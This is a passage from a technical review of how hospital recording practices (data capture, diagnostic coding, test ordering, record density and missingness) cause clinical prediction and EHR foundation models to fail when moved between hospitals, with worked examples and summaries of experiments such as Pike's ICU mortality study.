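Capture is low in every US network cited here. *Out-of-system Care and Recording of Patient Characteristics Critical for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2018) reports mean capture of 16% to 27% among 183,739 Medicare patients aged 65 or over in two provider networks. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020), in *External Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Patients with High Data-Completeness*, found means of 27% in a Massachusetts system and 26% in a North Carolina one. For younger adults, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, report means of 20% among Medicaid patients in Florida and 31% among commercially insured patients in Louisiana. They excluded patients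 with no captured encounters, so the averages for all patients would be lower.

Missing visits make patients look healthier than they are. Lee and colleagues calculated the Charlson index, a weighted count of serious diseases, once from hospital records alone and once with claims added. The records alone understated the index by an average of 2.24 points for Florida patients with capture below 10%, compared with 0.34 points for those with capture of 80% or more.

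Studies differ on how much capture is enough. Lee and colleagues found that records became acceptably accurate for 42 common conditions and medications once capture reached about 30%, whereas the threshold in the 2018 Medicare study was 60% for 40 variables. Both studies used the same standard of accuracy, so the thresholds probably differ because of the patients, the variables and the way each study calculated capture.

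The comparison between Florida and Louisiana also shows that sicker populations don't always have fuller records, although Rusanov and colleagues found more data for sicker patients within one hospital. In Lee and colleagues' training cohort, 43% of the Florida patients had a diagnosis of hypertension and 33% had type 2 diabetes, compared with 13% and 5% in Louisiana. Yet the Florida patients averaged fewer outpatient encounters in the year (8.6 against 11.4), and more of them had unknown smoking status (48% against 10%) and missing body mass index (18% against 10%). A model that learned from the Louisiana data to treat a short record as a sign of good health could therefore underestimate risk in Florida.

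Even within one research programme, sites vary widely in how completely their records cover a patient's care. Sulieman (2025) estimated this completeness with a loyalty score. With three years of history, the median score was 0.51, but at 7 sites (10.9%) it was below 0.2. Patients with incomes under $10,000 had the lowest scores of any income group.

The national health system also affects how much of a patient's care a hospital records. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, a study from Taiwan, notes that care there is cheap and easy to get, so people average 15 visits a year, many of them to local clinics for minor complaints. A hospital can therefore record a small share of its patients' visits without missing their serious illnesses. For this reason, the study includes a second calculation that excludes local clinics.

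Out-of-system care is mainly a recording difference, because the patient received the care but this hospital has no record of it. The Medicare studies support this reading. Lin and colleagues found similar illnesses in patients with high and low capture, and the 2018 study found only modest differences. But money, insurance and distance affect where people seek care and can also affect their health, so differences in capture may partly reflect differences in health.

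### How readily doctors diagnose

Doctors also differ in how readily they look for a disease and enter a code for it. Comparing regions directly can't separate these habits from residents' health, but following patients who move between regions is one way to do so.

*Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices* (Song et al., 2010) followed Medicare patients who moved, and grouped regions into fifths by how much care doctors there provided. Patients who started in the same fifth had similar numbers of diagnoses before moving, wherever they later went. Among those who started in the lowest fifth, the number of diagnoses rose by 101% in patients who moved to a higher fifth and by 62% in patients who moved within the lowest fifth. *Adjusting Risk Adjustment* (Finkelstein et al., 2017) also studied patients who moved, in order to separate patients' health from local diagnostic practice.

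Moving is unlikely to have made one group so much sicker than the other, so most of the gap probably reflects local practice. Some of the extra diagnoses may still be correct, since doctors who test more will find disease that others miss. Even correct extra diagnoses change what a code means, because adding mild cases makes the average patient with the diagnosis healthier. Butler and colleagues describe a version of this from cancer care, called the Will Rogers phenomenon, in which more sensitive tests move patients between disease stages without any change in their health. A model trained where doctors diagnose only obvious cases may overestimate the risk of patients with the same code at hospitals where doctors also diagnose mild ones.

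Payment also affects what hospitals record. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which practices recorded far more new diagnoses related to depression when they had a financial incentive to screen for it. They add that reimbursement rules can influence a visit's billing code more than the patient's reason for coming. Doctors also enter some codes when they only suspect a condition. In earlier work described by Rasmussen-Torvik and colleagues, a chest pain code was associated with a lower chance of a real heart attack, because doctors used it for so many patients who turned out not to have had one. Rasmussen-Torvik and colleagues expect such coding habits to vary between sites.

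Providers also choose codes of different specificity. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* gives the example of a woman pregnant with twins, for whom one provider may use a specific code and another may not. Many conditions never receive a code. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes research by Quan and colleagues in which diagnosis codes identified 83.1% of patients with metastatic cancer, 63.6% of those with complicated diabetes and 9.3% of those with weight loss. When doctors rarely code a condition, a small change in their coding habits could multiply the number of entries for it.

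### From care to database entries

Two hospitals that provide identical care and make identical diagnoses can still store different numbers of events, partly because their databases may take diagnoses from different sources. Billing data list diabetes again at each visit billed for it, whereas a problem list, the running summary of a patient's conditions, may hold a single entry for years. Over ten such visits, diabetes could produce ten events in one database and one in the other.

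Copying forward adds entries without new observations. If staff or software carry last year's problem list into today's visit, every old diagnosis can get a new date, even those that no longer apply. A model can't distinguish a copied diagnosis from a new one unless it is labeled as a copy in the data.

The number of vital signs in a patient's record depends on the hospital's equipment and its settings. A monitor that files a heart rate every 15 minutes creates 96 events a day, while a nurse who enters one every four hours creates six. The extra readings can contain useful information, such as a brief drop in heart rate that the nurse's entries would miss, but they also take up space in a model's context window.

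Converting a hospital's records to a shared format can remove events. Someone has to match each local code to a standard one, and a code without a match may be dropped or lose its meaning. A medication that the hospital gave every day can then be missing from every patient's converted record. A later section covers experiments on how much of a hospital's data is missing from a model's vocabulary.

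The table applies several of these causes, one at a time, to the invented patient with diabetes. Her illness is the same in every row.

| Change | Active days | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| The clinic adds two blood tests in March | 2 | 6 |
| The April visit repeats her diabetes diagnosis | 2 | 5 |
| She has her April test at another clinic | 1 | 3 |
| Conversion drops the metformin code | 2 | 3 |

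Only the two extra blood tests provide new information about her health. The last two changes each leave three events in her record, but one omits a follow-up visit and the other omits her treatment. A hospital's average record density doesn't distinguish between them.

### Why models fail to transport

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) explain how such differences affect a model. They define a site as a place at a particular time, so a model can also fail some years later at the hospital where it was trained. They argue that researchers should expect such failures in all probabilistic clinical models, including those that learn without labels.

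Researchers can control some causes. A model may have learned chance patterns in its training data, or used information that would not be available when making a real prediction. The target hospital may define a variable differently. Two hospitals that use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, may still choose different codes for equivalent tests.

Researchers can also use a model to answer the wrong question. A well-known model predicted whether pneumonia patients would survive with usual hospital care, but its developers wanted to use it to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma did well in the data because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model's low risk estimate was accurate for asthma patients who received that care, but would have been dangerously wrong for any sent home.

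Other causes are inherent in how hospitals produce data. First, the causes of disease, such as diet, genetics and exposure to medications, vary from place to place. The patients themselves therefore differ, and Lasko and colleagues consider the resulting differences in disease rates easy to correct, at least in simple linear models.

Site-specific processes are harder to deal with. A hospital can't directly observe the death of heart muscle that defines a heart attack. It records indirect evidence, such as blood tests, images and billing codes. Staff decide when to observe, which things to measure and how, and each decision can depend on the site as well as the patient. Since doctors often order a test because they suspect an abnormal result, the results in the record differ systematically from those that untested patients would have had:

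P(O | S = 1) ≠ P(O | S = 0),

where O is the result and S is 1 if someone ordered the test and 0 if nobody did.

A clinical model estimates P(Y | O), the probability of an outcome Y given all the observations O in the record. If it could use the true causes and effects of the disease instead, its predictions would not depend on the site. But the observations partly reflect local decisions, so a powerful enough model can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as what a weekend test or an order from a particular doctor implies about the outcome. Adding a second hospital's data to the training set can restore performance there, but performance at a third may still be close to random.

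Other researchers call patterns that reflect hospital routine shortcuts, and regard using them as cheating. Lasko and colleagues disagree, because the training task does not distinguish disease from hospital routine. Human experts use both. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered a scan and why. Removing every pattern that varies between sites would make a model more stable, but could discard much of what makes its predictions accurate. Lasko and colleagues expect inherent causes, which researchers cannot control, to account for many failures, but they knew of no experiment that had measured how much these causes contribute compared with the controllable ones.

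## How recording differences change a model's predictions in theory

### A lactate test at two hospitals

A difference in test ordering can make a model fail even when two hospitals treat identical patients. In an invented example, Hospital A orders lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis or shock, for 10% of its patients. Of those patients, 20% die, compared with 2% of the rest. Hospital B has an identical population but tests everyone. If testing doesn't affect who dies, B's death rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%, the same as A's overall rate.

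| Per 1,000 patients | A, with test | A, without test | B, with test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Actual death rate | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Prediction of a model trained at A | 20% | 2% | 20% |

A model trained at A that relies only on the presence of the test predicts a 20% risk for everyone at B, or 200 deaths when 38 occur. Its AUROC falls from 0.72 at A to 0.5 at B. A classifier trained on B's outcomes could lower the average prediction to 3.8%, but it could not rank patients by risk, because every patient at B has the same input.

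Moving a model from B to A causes an error that is easier to miss. The presence of the test never varies at B, so a model trained there learns nothing from it. At A, the model would predict a 3.8% risk for everyone. That would be correct on average, but its predictions would not reflect the tenfold difference in risk between patients with and without the test.

Using the lactate result, as well as whether the test was done, helps only partly. Suppose that 60 of A's 100 tested patients have normal lactate and 6 of them die, a rate of 10%. The rate is this high because doctors were already worried about these patients. Suppose also that 850 of the 900 patients whom A would not test have normal lactate, and 12 of them die. At B, 910 patients would then have normal results and 18 of them would die, a rate of 2%. The model from A would overstate their risk fivefold, although it would still correctly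 rank high results above normal ones. Nobody could calculate the correct rate from A's records, because they contain no lactate results for those 900 patients.

### How much history fits in the context window

Recording also determines how far back a model's input reaches. The Mamba models in the Columbia benchmark have a context window of 8,192 tokens, with one token per event. Dividing by the yearly means for diagnoses, medications, procedures and laboratory tests gives

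8,192 / 1,993.7 ≈ 4.1 years at Stanford's density, and

8,192 / 1,046.0 ≈ 7.8 years at Columbia's.

An entry 7,000 tokens back, such as one for a heart attack, would be about three and a half years old at Stanford's density and nearly seven years old at Columbia's. The same number of tokens therefore covers more years of a patient's history when a model moves from Stanford to Columbia, and fewer when it moves the other way. These estimates leave out other kinds of event that also take up tokens, so the true spans are somewhat shorter.

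The limit matters mainly for the heaviest users of care, who are often the sickest. Most patients' records would fit in the window many times over. The median Stanford patient has 121 events in total, and the Columbia training set of Jeanselme and colleagues has 1.56 billion events for 4.0 million patients, or about 391 each. A patient one standard deviation above the mean for laboratory tests alone would fill the window in about 11 months at Stanford and 17 months at Columbia. Because Stanford's public subset favours patients with full records, the 4.1 years describes a heavy user better than a typical one.

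### Learning local event rates

Next-event training rewards a model for reproducing the frequencies in its source data. Suppose that 1,000 patients at Hospital A have the same history, and that lactate is the next event for 100 of them. If the model gives lactate a probability p, the loss from these steps is at least

−100 ln p − 900 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.10. At a hospital where lactate always follows that history, each such step would cost −ln 0.10 = 2.30, although a locally trained model could reduce the cost to almost zero.

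Some applications use these frequencies directly in their predictions. *EveryQuery* (2026), which proposes an alternative to next-event training, explains that models trained this way usually forecast an event by generating many possible futures for a patient, one event at a time, and calculating the share that contain the event. With 200 simulated futures, about 20 would have lactate as the next event, whatever the target hospital's policy. A forecast of a new diabetes diagnosis would likewise reflect how readily doctors at the source hospital enter the diabetes code.

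Frozen transfer, as in the Columbia test, avoids this direct effect because a local classifier replaces the model's own probabilities. But the classifier uses a representation trained to predict the next events recorded at Stanford, the source hospital, so the representation could lack distinctions that didn't help with that prediction.

Record density also affects how much each event type and patient contributes to training, because every token adds one term to the loss. Diagnoses make up 2.9% of events across the four types in Stanford's public subset and 9.5% at Columbia. If the full pretraining data have a similar mix, diagnoses contribute far less to the loss, relative to laboratory tests, for a Stanford model than for a Columbia model. Patients with long records also contribute more than other patients. Wornow and colleagues took one stretch of each patient's record per pass through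 the data, up to the length of the context window. With an 8,192-token window, a very heavy user of healthcare therefore supplied up to 68 times as many tokens as the median patient.

### Sequences without dates

Because the Stanford model uses only the order of events, five glucose results from five days in hospital produce the same tokens as five from annual checkups, provided the values fall in the same deciles. Other codes, such as one for an admission, may help the model distinguish the two cases, but it can't calculate how often the tests were done. If a hospital starts storing three events per test instead of one, the sequence grows as much as if doctors had ordered three times as many tests.

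The mix of time scales can make prediction harder even within one hospital. Wornow and colleagues found that Brier scores were 14% worse for patients with the most irregular gaps between events than for those with the least irregular. Models with longer context windows handled irregular records better. Patients with irregular records may also be harder to predict for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

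Adding dates would let a model distinguish many records made in one week from the same number spread over a decade. It would also give the model another hospital-specific pattern to learn, because hospitals differ in how soon they bring patients back. A six-week gap could be the standard follow-up interval at one hospital but indicate a missed appointment at another.

### Codes that go unrecorded at random

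The simplest formal treatment of recording differences assumes that they are unrelated to the patient. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) describe a regional healthcare provider where 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a record of vaccination. According to public data, the true share of vaccinated adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people were presumably vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that did not report to the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in patients' health.

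In the paper's model, both hospitals have the same joint distribution of true features X and outcomes Y. The record contains

X̃ⱼ = Xⱼ · ξⱼ,

where ξⱼ is 1 if the hospital captures feature j and 0 if it does not. Each hospital misses feature j at a constant rate mⱼ, independently of everything else about the patient. An unrecorded code therefore looks exactly like a true zero.

Suppose that 20% of patients have diabetes, and that an outcome occurs in 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. The source hospital records every case, so patients without a diabetes code have a risk of 10%. The target hospital misses half the cases. Its patients without a code are the 10% of all patients who have unrecorded diabetes and the 80% who don't have the disease, so their risk is (0.10 × 30% + 0.80 × 10%) / 0.90 = 12.2%. The absence of a code therefore corresponds to a different risk at each hospital, although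 the disease and its consequences are the same.

If the data marked each empty field as "unrecorded" or "truly absent", the best prediction for a given input would be the same at both hospitals. Zhou and colleagues prove this for missingness that is random or depends only on features that are always recorded. Lists of events have no such markers, so a patient without a diabetes code has one token fewer whether the diabetes is absent or unrecorded.

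Two of the paper's examples show how badly linear models can transfer. In one, two features carry the same information, like two codes for one disease. The source hospital nearly always records only one, and the target hospital nearly always records only the other. The best linear model at the source therefore puts almost all its weight on a feature that is nearly always zero at the target. As each hospital gets closer to recording only one feature, the model's squared error at the target approaches the variance of Y, which is the error from predicting the average for everyone.

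The source model does worse in the other example. Let Y = 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and let X₂ = −3X₁ plus noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The source records both features, so its best model uses the weights 3 and 1. The target never records X₁. Since X₂ tends to fall as X₁ rises, their contributions to Y nearly cancel, and the best weight for X₂ alone is only 0.1. The source model still gives X₂ a weight of 1, so its mean squared error is 10, five times the error of 2 from predicting the average. Other coefficients can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

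Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that needs no outcomes from the target hospital. Nobody can generally tell from the data how much a hospital misses: a code found in 25% of records could reflect a disease that affects 25% of patients, or one that affects 50% and goes unrecorded half the time. But the ratio between the hospitals is enough, and it follows from how often each feature appears:

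ρⱼ = (1 − mⱼ at target) / (1 − mⱼ at source) = P(X̃ⱼ ≠ 0 at target) / P(X̃ⱼ ≠ 0 at source).

If a code appears in 20% of source records and 10% of target records, ρ is 0.5. Researchers can then delete half of the source's entries for that code at random and train a new model on what remains. This works for any type of model, but only if the target records each feature no more often than the source does. For linear models, there is a formula that works in both directions:

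β = E[X̃ₜᵀX̃ₜ]⁻¹ (ρ ⊙ E[X̃ₛᵀY]),

where s and t denote the source and target, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The target's unlabelled records supply the first expectation, and the source's labelled records supply the other. (The published formula has 1 − ρ where ρ should be, apparently a slip, since the derivation in the appendix arrives at ρ.)

The correction worked well on simulated data but failed on real data. Zhou and colleagues tested it on predicting death within 48 hours at two eICU hospitals with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. Uncorrected linear models had AUROCs of 0.593 and 0.576 when moved between the hospitals. The formula lowered these to 0.540 and 0.556, and random deletion lowered them to 0.555 and 0.511. They note that the two hospitals probably had different patients and that doctors choose tests according to a patient's condition, which would violate both main assumptions.

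### When measurement depends on the patient

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, drop the assumption that missingness is random. They distinguish the measurements a hospital could have made, X, from those it did make, X*. The observation process consists of O, the set of tests performed, and E, the time since the last encounter. A clinical presence shift is a change in the distribution of O and E while P(X) and P(Y | X, E, O) stay the same. This shift changes both the recorded data X* and their relationship to the outcome Y.

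The lactate example satisfies this definition only if X includes whatever made doctors at Hospital A order the test. If they ordered it because of low blood pressure, which Hospital B could also measure, it does. If they ordered it because a patient looked grey, which X does not include, then patients with the same X and a lactate test have a higher death rate at A than at B. P(Y | X, E, O) then differs between the hospitals, so the example does not satisfy the definition.

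A common precaution is to remove information about the observation process before training, in the hope that the model will transfer better. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues instead train a model called DeepJoint to predict three things from one shared representation: when the next measurement will happen, which tests it will include, and how long the patient will survive. They support this choice with an existing theorem on models with several outputs. Under a small change to the input, the expected change in loss is proportional to

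√[(1 + (2/M) Σ cᵤᵥ) / M],

where M is the number of outputs, cᵤᵥ measures how strongly the gradients of the loss for outputs u and v are correlated, and the sum runs over all pairs. With three uncorrelated outputs, the expression equals 0.58, compared with 1 for a single output. With perfectly correlated outputs, it stays at 1 however many there are.

The theorem assumes that the gradients are independent and identically distributed, that they average zero because training has converged, and that the change to the input is infinitesimal. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is unlikely to hold between medical settings. A change from testing 10% of patients to testing all of them, for example, would violate it.

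Their experiment used 31,692 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC-IV, and treated weekends as a second setting because doctors order tests differently then. For each method, they trained one model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, then tested both on weekend patients. They measured performance with the C-index, which extends AUROC to survival times. DeepJoint's overall C-index differed by 0.011 between the two versions. The difference was also 0.011 for a model that received the timing and missingness as inputs but did not predict them, and 0.016 for one that ignored both. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so these results do not establish that DeepJoint transfers better, nor do they support the idea that ignoring the observation process helps.

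### Whether agreement between hospitals identifies biology

Shahin and colleagues prove that we cannot tell whether a model has learned biology and ignored local practice by checking whether its scores have the same relationship with death at several hospitals.

Let Z* be a patient's true physiological state and Z the model's representation of the patient. Biology is shared if P(Y | Z*) is the same at every hospital. But researchers observe only Z, and if biology is shared and test orders affect the outcome in no other way, then

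P(Y | Z, hospital) = Σ P(Y | Z*) · P(Z* | Z, hospital),

where the sum runs over all true states. The outcome for a given Z can therefore vary between hospitals because P(Z* | Z, hospital), the mix of true states behind the same representation, varies.

Agreement between hospitals follows if three conditions all hold. The first is shared biology. The second is exclusion, which means that once the true state and the hospital are fixed, neither the test order nor the representation affects the outcome. The third is representation sufficiency, which means that patients with the same representation Z have the same mix of true states at every hospital. A reliable disagreement means that at least one condition is false, but it does not identify which one.

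In the paper's worked example, 30% of patients have sepsis at one hospital (C here) and 70% at another (D). At both hospitals, patients with sepsis have an 80% risk of death and other patients have a 20% risk, and the model flags 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it as high-risk.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
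| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 | 510 |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| Death rate among unflagged patients | 22.7% | 32.4% |

The death rate among flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points higher at D than at C, although sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals and the model is equally accurate. This is because 95% of flagged patients at D have sepsis, compared with 79% at C.

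Every combination of hospital, flag and death would have the same frequency as before if the flag were never wrong, 34% of C's patients and 66% of D's had sepsis, and 67.6% of sepsis patients died at C and 77.3% at D because care differed. In the original account, moving a sepsis patient from C to D does not change the risk of death, whereas in this one it raises the risk by 9.6 percentage points. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would be enough to detect the gap in death rates with 80% power, but these data cannot distinguish the two accounts at any sample size.

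Such gaps should be common, because Shahin and colleagues prove that in models with a finite number of states, shared biology produces a difference between hospitals for almost all parameter values. Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove shared biology either. An unmeasured factor could raise risk for half the patients at one hospital and lower it equally for the other half, leaving the average for each value of Z unchanged. Agreement still makes shared biology more plausible, because such exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

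If doctors order lactate tests partly because they suspect a high result, nobody can recover the distribution of lactate among untested patients from a single hospital's data. Nobody can then separate how much of the model's information about death comes from lactate values and how much comes from the decision to test. A token such as "glucose, group 9" combines both kinds of information, because it appears only when someone ordered the test.

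### Measurements that settle the question

More information can show which of the two accounts of hospitals C and D is correct. For example, researchers could give every patient at both hospitals a reference test that shows whether the patient really has sepsis. The results would show whether the true rates are 30% and 70% or 34% and 66%, and researchers could then compare deaths among sepsis patients directly. More generally, researchers can use a test performed on every patient to determine whether biology is shared if the test result captures everything about physiology that matters for the outcome, the test works the same way at every hospital, and every physiological state occurs at every hospital.

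Two imperfect tests can also be enough to work out the death rates with and without sepsis at each hospital. Suppose every patient at both hospitals has both tests, each test does better than chance and has the same error rates at both hospitals, and sepsis is more common at one hospital than the other. Suppose also that, given the hospital and whether the patient has sepsis, the tests' errors are independent of each other and of whether the patient dies. The two tests have four possible combinations of results, so each hospital supplies three independent frequencies, or six in all. There are also six unknowns, which are the sepsis rate at each hospital and two error rates for each test. Researchers can solve for these and then for the death rates.

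Nearly all inpatients get a complete blood count, but routine testing alone is not enough because it removes the selection caused by ordering but not the difference in patients. Blood tests are also unlikely to have independent errors. For example, two markers of inflammation can both rise after surgery in a patient without an infection.

Without such tests, researchers can calculate how inaccurate the model's flag would have to be for shared biology to explain a gap. If the error rate is the same in both directions and at both hospitals, shared biology could explain a gap of at most 7.5 points at an error rate of 5%, and at most 16 points at 10%. Explaining a gap of 9.6 points would require an error rate of at least 6.3%. If a review of patients' charts found an error rate of 2%, shared biology could not explain that gap under these assumptions. Randomised or policy-driven changes in test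 ordering would also provide evidence, because they change how patients are observed without changing the patients themselves.

### From small models to pretrained ones

These results do not all apply equally to a pretrained model with 120 million parameters. The error calculations by Zhou and colleagues are for linear models, and more flexible models can have lower errors. In a simulation with two interchangeable features, the linear model's error at the target was 1.26 times the variance of the outcome. A model built from decision trees had an error of 0.17 times the variance, as low as that of a model trained on the target's own labels. It could learn to use whichever feature was present because the source occasionally recorded the less common one. A large pretrained model might similarly learn to treat a metformin prescription as a sign of unrecorded diabetes, if its source data contained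 enough such cases.

Flexible models did not always solve the problem. When the simulated features had different effects on the outcome, the tree model's error at the target was 0.48 and a small neural network's was 0.32, compared with 0.20 for each type of model when trained at the target. Random deletion could in principle be used with pretrained models too, but a hospital that downloads only a model's weights has no source records to delete from.

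The Stanford model's next-event training makes it predict which test comes next, so it has in effect done part of what DeepJoint does, though without the timing. But the guarantee from the theorem behind DeepJoint covers only tiny changes in the input, so it offers little reassurance for large models.

Shahin and colleagues prove the broadest limit. Their worked example is binary, but they can construct a rival explanation for any fixed representation, including a continuous one, so using a larger frozen model does not avoid the limit. Their framework treats each patient at a single point in time and assumes that the representation reflects physiology in the same way at every hospital. Letting this relationship vary by hospital, as it would with differences in recording, only adds possible explanations. The framework does not cover continued pretraining, which changes the representation,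 or cases in which a test result leads to treatment that changes the outcome.

Despite this limit, a hospital can measure whether a model transfers without knowing why. In the sepsis example, a classifier trained on D's own outcomes would learn the correct 77.3% for flagged patients whichever explanation is true.

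## Experiments that remove measurements or compare thin and dense records

Researchers can isolate the effect of recording practices on a model by deleting measurements from one set of patients' records, because the patients stay the same. Comparing two real hospitals cannot isolate this effect, since they always differ in other ways too. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, deleted measurements from intensive care records and also tested which kinds of information in them remain useful at other hospitals.

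### Values, trajectories and observation patterns

Forty-eight hours after a patient enters intensive care, Pike's models predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The snapshot model has 42 inputs, mostly the latest value of each measurement, such as heart rate or creatinine (a marker of kidney function). The trajectory model keeps these and adds summaries of how severe and how variable the values have been and whether they are rising or falling, for a total of 326 inputs. The pattern model keeps all 326 and adds how often and when staff took each measurement, for a total of 510.

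Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that MIMIC-IV comes from. One test used 21,682 patients from the same hospital in later years, and the other used 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in eICU.

| Model | Log loss, same hospital | Log loss, 204 others | AUROC, same hospital | AUROC, 204 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.2979 | 0.3087 | 0.849 | 0.790 |
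| Trajectory | 0.2843 | 0.2943 | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Pattern | 0.2787 | 0.2953 | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The snapshot model's log loss at the eICU hospitals was 0.064 lower than the 0.373 that would result from predicting eICU's average death rate of 12.3% for every patient. Trajectories reduced log loss by a further 0.0145 at these hospitals, slightly more than the 0.0136 at the original hospital. When Pike resampled the training patients and refitted the models 30 times, the trajectory model beat the snapshot model at the eICU hospitals every time.

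Observation patterns were less dependable. They reduced log loss by 0.0056 at the original hospital but increased it by 0.0011 at the eICU hospitals (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to +0.0036). When Pike weighted every hospital equally, the increase was 0.0034 and the interval excluded zero. The pattern model did better than the trajectory model in 11 of the 30 refits and at 48% of the hospitals.

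These effects are small compared with the overall loss of accuracy. The AUROCs of the snapshot and pattern models were both 0.058 lower at the eICU hospitals than at the original hospital. Most of the decline would therefore have happened without any explicit information about monitoring. Differences between the patients may explain part of it. The simpler models also depend on local practice, because a latest value requires at least one measurement and a trend requires at least two.

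The test also leaves out some recording differences that would occur in a real transfer. Pike dropped the Glasgow Coma Scale, a consciousness score, because the databases code it differently, and removed ventilation status from the models for eICU because it could not be defined comparably there.

Observation patterns improved predictions at new hospitals when the training data came from many hospitals. Pike trained models on eICU and tested them at eICU hospitals left out of training, where patterns reduced log loss by 0.0040. When models trained on the full eICU population were tested on the two sets of Boston patients, patterns reduced log loss by 0.0054 and 0.0038. The reductions were 0.0084 and 0.0020 when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients. Adding the later Boston patients to the original training set, however, produced no clear benefit at eICU.

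The variety of hospitals in the training data may therefore matter more than the number of patients. A model trained at 200 hospitals can learn which monitoring habits accompany severe illness in most places, while a model trained at one cannot distinguish those habits from local ones. But eICU also differs from the Boston data in its patients and variable definitions, and Pike acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of variety.

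### Equal counts, different timing

Pike next deleted measurements from the test records, recalculated every input and reran the existing models without retraining them. In one set of tests, Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, chosen in one of three ways: at random, by taking the most recent, or by spreading them across the 48 hours.

If a nurse recorded a patient's heart rate every hour, for example, all three methods would keep 12 of the 48 readings, so the three records would have the same density. The most recent 12 would cover only the last half-day, and the evenly spread 12 would be four hours apart. A random 12 would often leave a gap of eight hours or more.

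Prediction quality depended on which measurements were kept. For models trained in Boston and tested on eICU, spreading the measurements instead of selecting them randomly reduced log loss by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.043 for the pattern model. The 0.043 reduction is about three times the improvement that trajectories had originally added. Keeping the most recent measurements instead of random ones also helped the pattern model much more than the trajectory model.

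Removing the last 12 hours of measurements had the opposite effect. Compared with deleting the same number of measurements at random, it raised log loss by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.032 for the pattern model. A likely reason is that the pattern model had learned what a long gap in measurements means in Boston, where staff may stop measuring something because the patient has improved. In the altered records, the gap was there only because Pike had deleted the readings.

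The timing tests do not completely isolate observation patterns, because changing which measurements are kept also changes the information about the patient's body. However, this affects both models, and the trajectory model changed far less. A model that relies on when staff take measurements could therefore transfer poorly between two hospitals even if their records are equally dense.

### Recovery after retraining

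Pike trained models within eICU and tested them at eICU hospitals left out of training to find out whether thinner records make observation patterns useless or only different from those in the training data. The table shows the change in log loss from adding observation patterns to the trajectory model, so negative numbers mean the patterns improved predictions.

| Test records | Original models | Recalibrated | Retrained on equally thin records |
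|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.0040 | – | – |
| Half the measurements | −0.0007 | −0.0023 | −0.0038 |
| A quarter of the measurements | +0.0050 | −0.0002 | −0.0041 |
| Last 12 hours missing | +0.0180 | +0.0078 | – |

Retraining restored the whole benefit, even with three-quarters of the measurements removed. The remaining measurements still contained the necessary information, but the original models predicted poorly from them because they had been trained on complete records. Recalibration, which only shifts and rescales the predicted risks, was enough when records were moderately thinned, but not when they were severely thinned or missing half a day of measurements.

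Retraining the pattern model on quarter-density records made it 0.0175 worse on complete records, a loss larger than the benefit of trajectories in the transfer test. A hospital that adapted a model to sparse records could therefore lose accuracy if new monitors later made its records denser.

Pike also blended the predictions of the two Boston models, using outcomes from 10,909 other eICU patients to set the weights. The weight on the pattern model fell from 0.50 with complete records to 0.26 with half the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter. The blend had a lower log loss than recalibrating the pattern model alone, and its advantage grew as records became thinner.

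Pike's retraining on thinned records resembles the random-deletion method of Zhou and colleagues, which made predictions worse when they moved models between two real eICU hospitals. Pike's task was easier because the gaps in the test records were random by design, whereas gaps in real records depend partly on how ill the patients are.

### What hand-built features leave open

Pike's models use hand-built features and are not foundation models. Pike could therefore decide in advance which inputs describe the patient's condition and which describe the monitoring, and leave out the second group. A foundation model takes in a sequence of events that mixes the two. The study therefore estimates how much monitoring information contributes to prediction at a new hospital, but not how much a pretrained model relies on it.

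Even the firmer result, that trajectories help at the eICU hospitals, depended on the choice of model. Trajectories helped three kinds of model built from decision trees, but a penalised logistic regression got worse as Pike added inputs. Frozen transfer also uses a logistic regression, but it works on a compact representation from the pretrained model rather than on hundreds of raw summaries.

Pike's main test also omitted the local classifier that frozen transfer adds, and applied the Boston models to eICU unchanged. Recalibration recovered some of the benefit of patterns, so a local classifier might recover at least as much, but Pike's experiments do not test this.

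Finally, deleting measurements can imitate a move from a hospital that measures a lot to one that measures less, but not the reverse, because researchers can't add readings that a sparse record never had. All of Pike's patients also spent at least 48 hours in intensive care, where staff measure everyone frequently, so the results may not carry over to outpatients with two glucose tests a year.

### Hiding measurements during pretraining

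A model could also be trained on thinner records from the start. Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) pretrained AID-MAE this way in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*. AID-MAE is closer to a foundation model than Pike's because it learns from unlabelled records, although it uses a fixed table rather than a list of events.

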